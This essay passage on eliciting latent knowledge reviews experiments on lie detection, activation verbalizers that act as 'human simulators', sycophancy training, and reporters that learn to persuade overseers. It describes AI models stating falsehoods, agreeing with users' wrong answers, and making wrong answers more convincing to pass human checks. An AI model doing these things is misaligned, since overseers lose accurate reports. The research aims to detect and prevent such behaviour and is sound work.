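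More recent test beds cover a wider range of dishonest behaviour. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied models that state things they believe to be false. The most effective remedies were fine-tuning on general anti-deception data and prompts that encourage honesty. Anthropic research published in 2026 draws on the MASK benchmark, in which a model answers a question first when asked neutrally and then under pressure. A contradiction between the two answers counts as a lie. The test needs no outside source of truth, so it is attractive for questions that nobody can answer. But a human simulator would give the same wrong answer with or without pressure, so the test would miss it.

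### Whether the reporter reads the predictor at all

A reporter that answers in sentences is closer to what ARC had in mind than a probe, which can only give a score. Researchers have built several such reporters by training or prompting one language model to describe another's activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* whether these descriptions contain anything the describing model couldn't have worked out from the input text.

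The experiment tested two methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. Latent Interpretation Tuning trains the describer to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model that needs no extra training. As a control, the same model answered from the text alone. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
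|---|---|---|
| Latent Interpretation Tuning | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text alone, no activations | 64% | 68% |

Neither method beat the control on average, so good scores on these questions are not evidence that a describer draws on the other model's knowledge. Li and colleagues also reconstructed the input text from the activations and answered the questions from the reconstruction. This did about as well as Latent Interpretation Tuning on most questions.

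Li and colleagues then invented people and taught the target model facts about them that the describer didn't have. When the facts fitted the names, such as a country that matched the surname, Latent Interpretation Tuning on Llama got the country right 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% when they shuffled the facts among the names, and to zero when the names and facts were wholly invented. The target model had learned the invented facts, but the describer didn't report them. Given activations from the shuffled version, the describer more often gave answers that suited the names than answers the target had learned.

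The describer thus behaved much like a human simulator, relying on its own knowledge instead of the target's. In the reverse case, where only the describer had information about the invented people, Latent Interpretation Tuning still gave the "right" facts 12% to 45% of the time. Some of these matches may be due to chance, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

Li and colleagues used models of about eight billion parameters and mainly question-answering tasks, so stronger describers might do better. The control is useful at any model size. A team testing a vault reporter should train a second reporter that gets the footage, the actions and the forecast but not the rest of the predictor's state. If both reporters do equally well on the test questions, the team has no evidence that the first one translates the predictor's state.

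Li and colleagues also suggest using inputs on which the two models would answer differently, and checking whether the describer's answer changes when it gets the target's activations. In the vault example, a team could compare two predictors that forecast the same intact image for the same plan, one because it predicts that the camera's memory will fail and the other because it predicts no theft. Only a translator would give different answers for the two predictors.

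### Raising the level of help

A team can also test reporters by varying the AI help, which changes how much the overseer knows. The team trains one reporter on labels from unaided people, another on labels from people with some help and a third on labels from people with more, then asks all three the same questions. As the help increases, a simulator's answers change with the overseer's, while a translator's stay the same.

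In the earlier example with 1,000 hidden thefts, AI help let humans detect 300 more. When the labels switch from unaided to assisted, a pure simulator changes its answer on all 300, while a translator changes none. If a reporter changes its answer on 90, it had already found the other 210 without the overseer's help, which suggests that it translates in some cases and simulates in others.

Steady answers are a good sign only if they are also correct, since a reporter that always simulates the same ignorant person gives steady answers too. Changing answers can also mislead, because better labels give any reporter more correct examples of difficult thefts, so even an imperfect translator may improve. Keeping a single trained reporter and changing only the description of the overseer in its input can reduce this confusion. The reporter's parameters stay the same, so any change in its answers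 must come from the description.

The test is limited by the highest level of help the overseers receive. If the best-informed overseers detect 980 of 1,000 thefts, the experimenters can check the reporter's answers on those 980, but they can use the other 20 only if they know the truth from another source. A reporter could translate the predictor's knowledge wherever people can learn the truth, and simulate what people would believe everywhere else. Translation might be easy for familiar facts and much harder for alien ones, so a reporter that tells the truth at every level tested could still fail at the next.

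### Describing the overseer to the model

The experiments in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) come closest to this last version of the test. Each compared training with correct descriptions of the evaluator against two controls, one with no descriptions and one with shuffled descriptions that didn't match the feedback.

In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B learned from politically slanted answers to 3,240 pairs of prompts, with descriptions that named one of four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. At deployment, the label was "unbiased", which had never appeared in training. On 1,350 new pairs, 64.8% of the answers were even-handed, against 49.8% without descriptions and 49.4% with shuffled ones. The model scored 82.0% before this training, so the correct descriptions preserved a little under half of the even-handedness that was otherwise lost. The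 AI model that graded the answers came from the same family as the one that wrote the training answers, so the paper treats the figures as indicating only the direction of the effect.

The second experiment has true answers. Qwen2.5 7B had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility s:

| User's answer | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
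|---|---|---|
| Right | s or 1, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and at deployment it was labeled as zero. The model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% without descriptions and 47.6% with shuffled ones. Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% and 48.4% in those two conditions. These are averages over nine runs with different random seeds. In three of the nine, the method failed to overcome the model's original tendency to agree, so a team that trains only once could easily get a bad run.

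When the experimenters varied the label on the finished model, it agreed with wrong answers less often under strict labels and more often under permissive ones. The controls' answers hardly changed. By the rising-help test, the model's answers follow the evaluator. The method is designed to produce this result, in the hope that a good enough description of the evaluator will lead to the truth.

The addition task makes that step easy. Whenever s was below 1, the training reward already favoured telling users that their wrong answers were wrong, so the label of zero only extended a pattern the model had seen. If all values of s were equally likely, a model without the label would earn the same average reward for accepting a wrong answer as for rejecting it. The experiment shows that descriptions can help a model sort good feedback from bad. It had no questions like the one about a vault theft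 that nobody understands, where no overseer in training would reward the right answer.

### When the reporter can persuade the overseer

So far, the overseer's knowledge has been independent of the reporter. But if people score the reporter's answers after reading them, as in ARC's setup, training might also teach it to make wrong answers convincing. Mallen and colleagues note that AI assistants tend to agree with users' misconceptions, probably because their training relies too heavily on human feedback. The addition experiment only weakly supports this explanation. Qwen2.5 wrongly agreed 47.4% of the time before training and 47.9% after training on the flawed reward without descriptions, so the reward didn't remove the habit or noticeably create it.

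A pessimistic commenter on Christiano's post expected that training a reporter by checking its answers for plausibility would make them much more plausible but only somewhat more correct. Christiano replied that each added check rules out more bad ways of answering, and that eventually, what matters is whether telling the truth is the easiest way to pass them all. AI help adds such checks, but it also makes the standard the reporter has to satisfy more predictable.

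A team can measure persuasion by recording each overseer's answer before and after they see the reporter's. Suppose that during training, the share of answers that overseers approve rises from 70% to 85%, while the share that are correct stays at 65%. The reporter has become more convincing without becoming more accurate. If overseers switch from right answers to the reporter's wrong ones more often as training goes on, the labels are getting worse, and the team should go back to labels that overseers give without seeing the reporter's answer.
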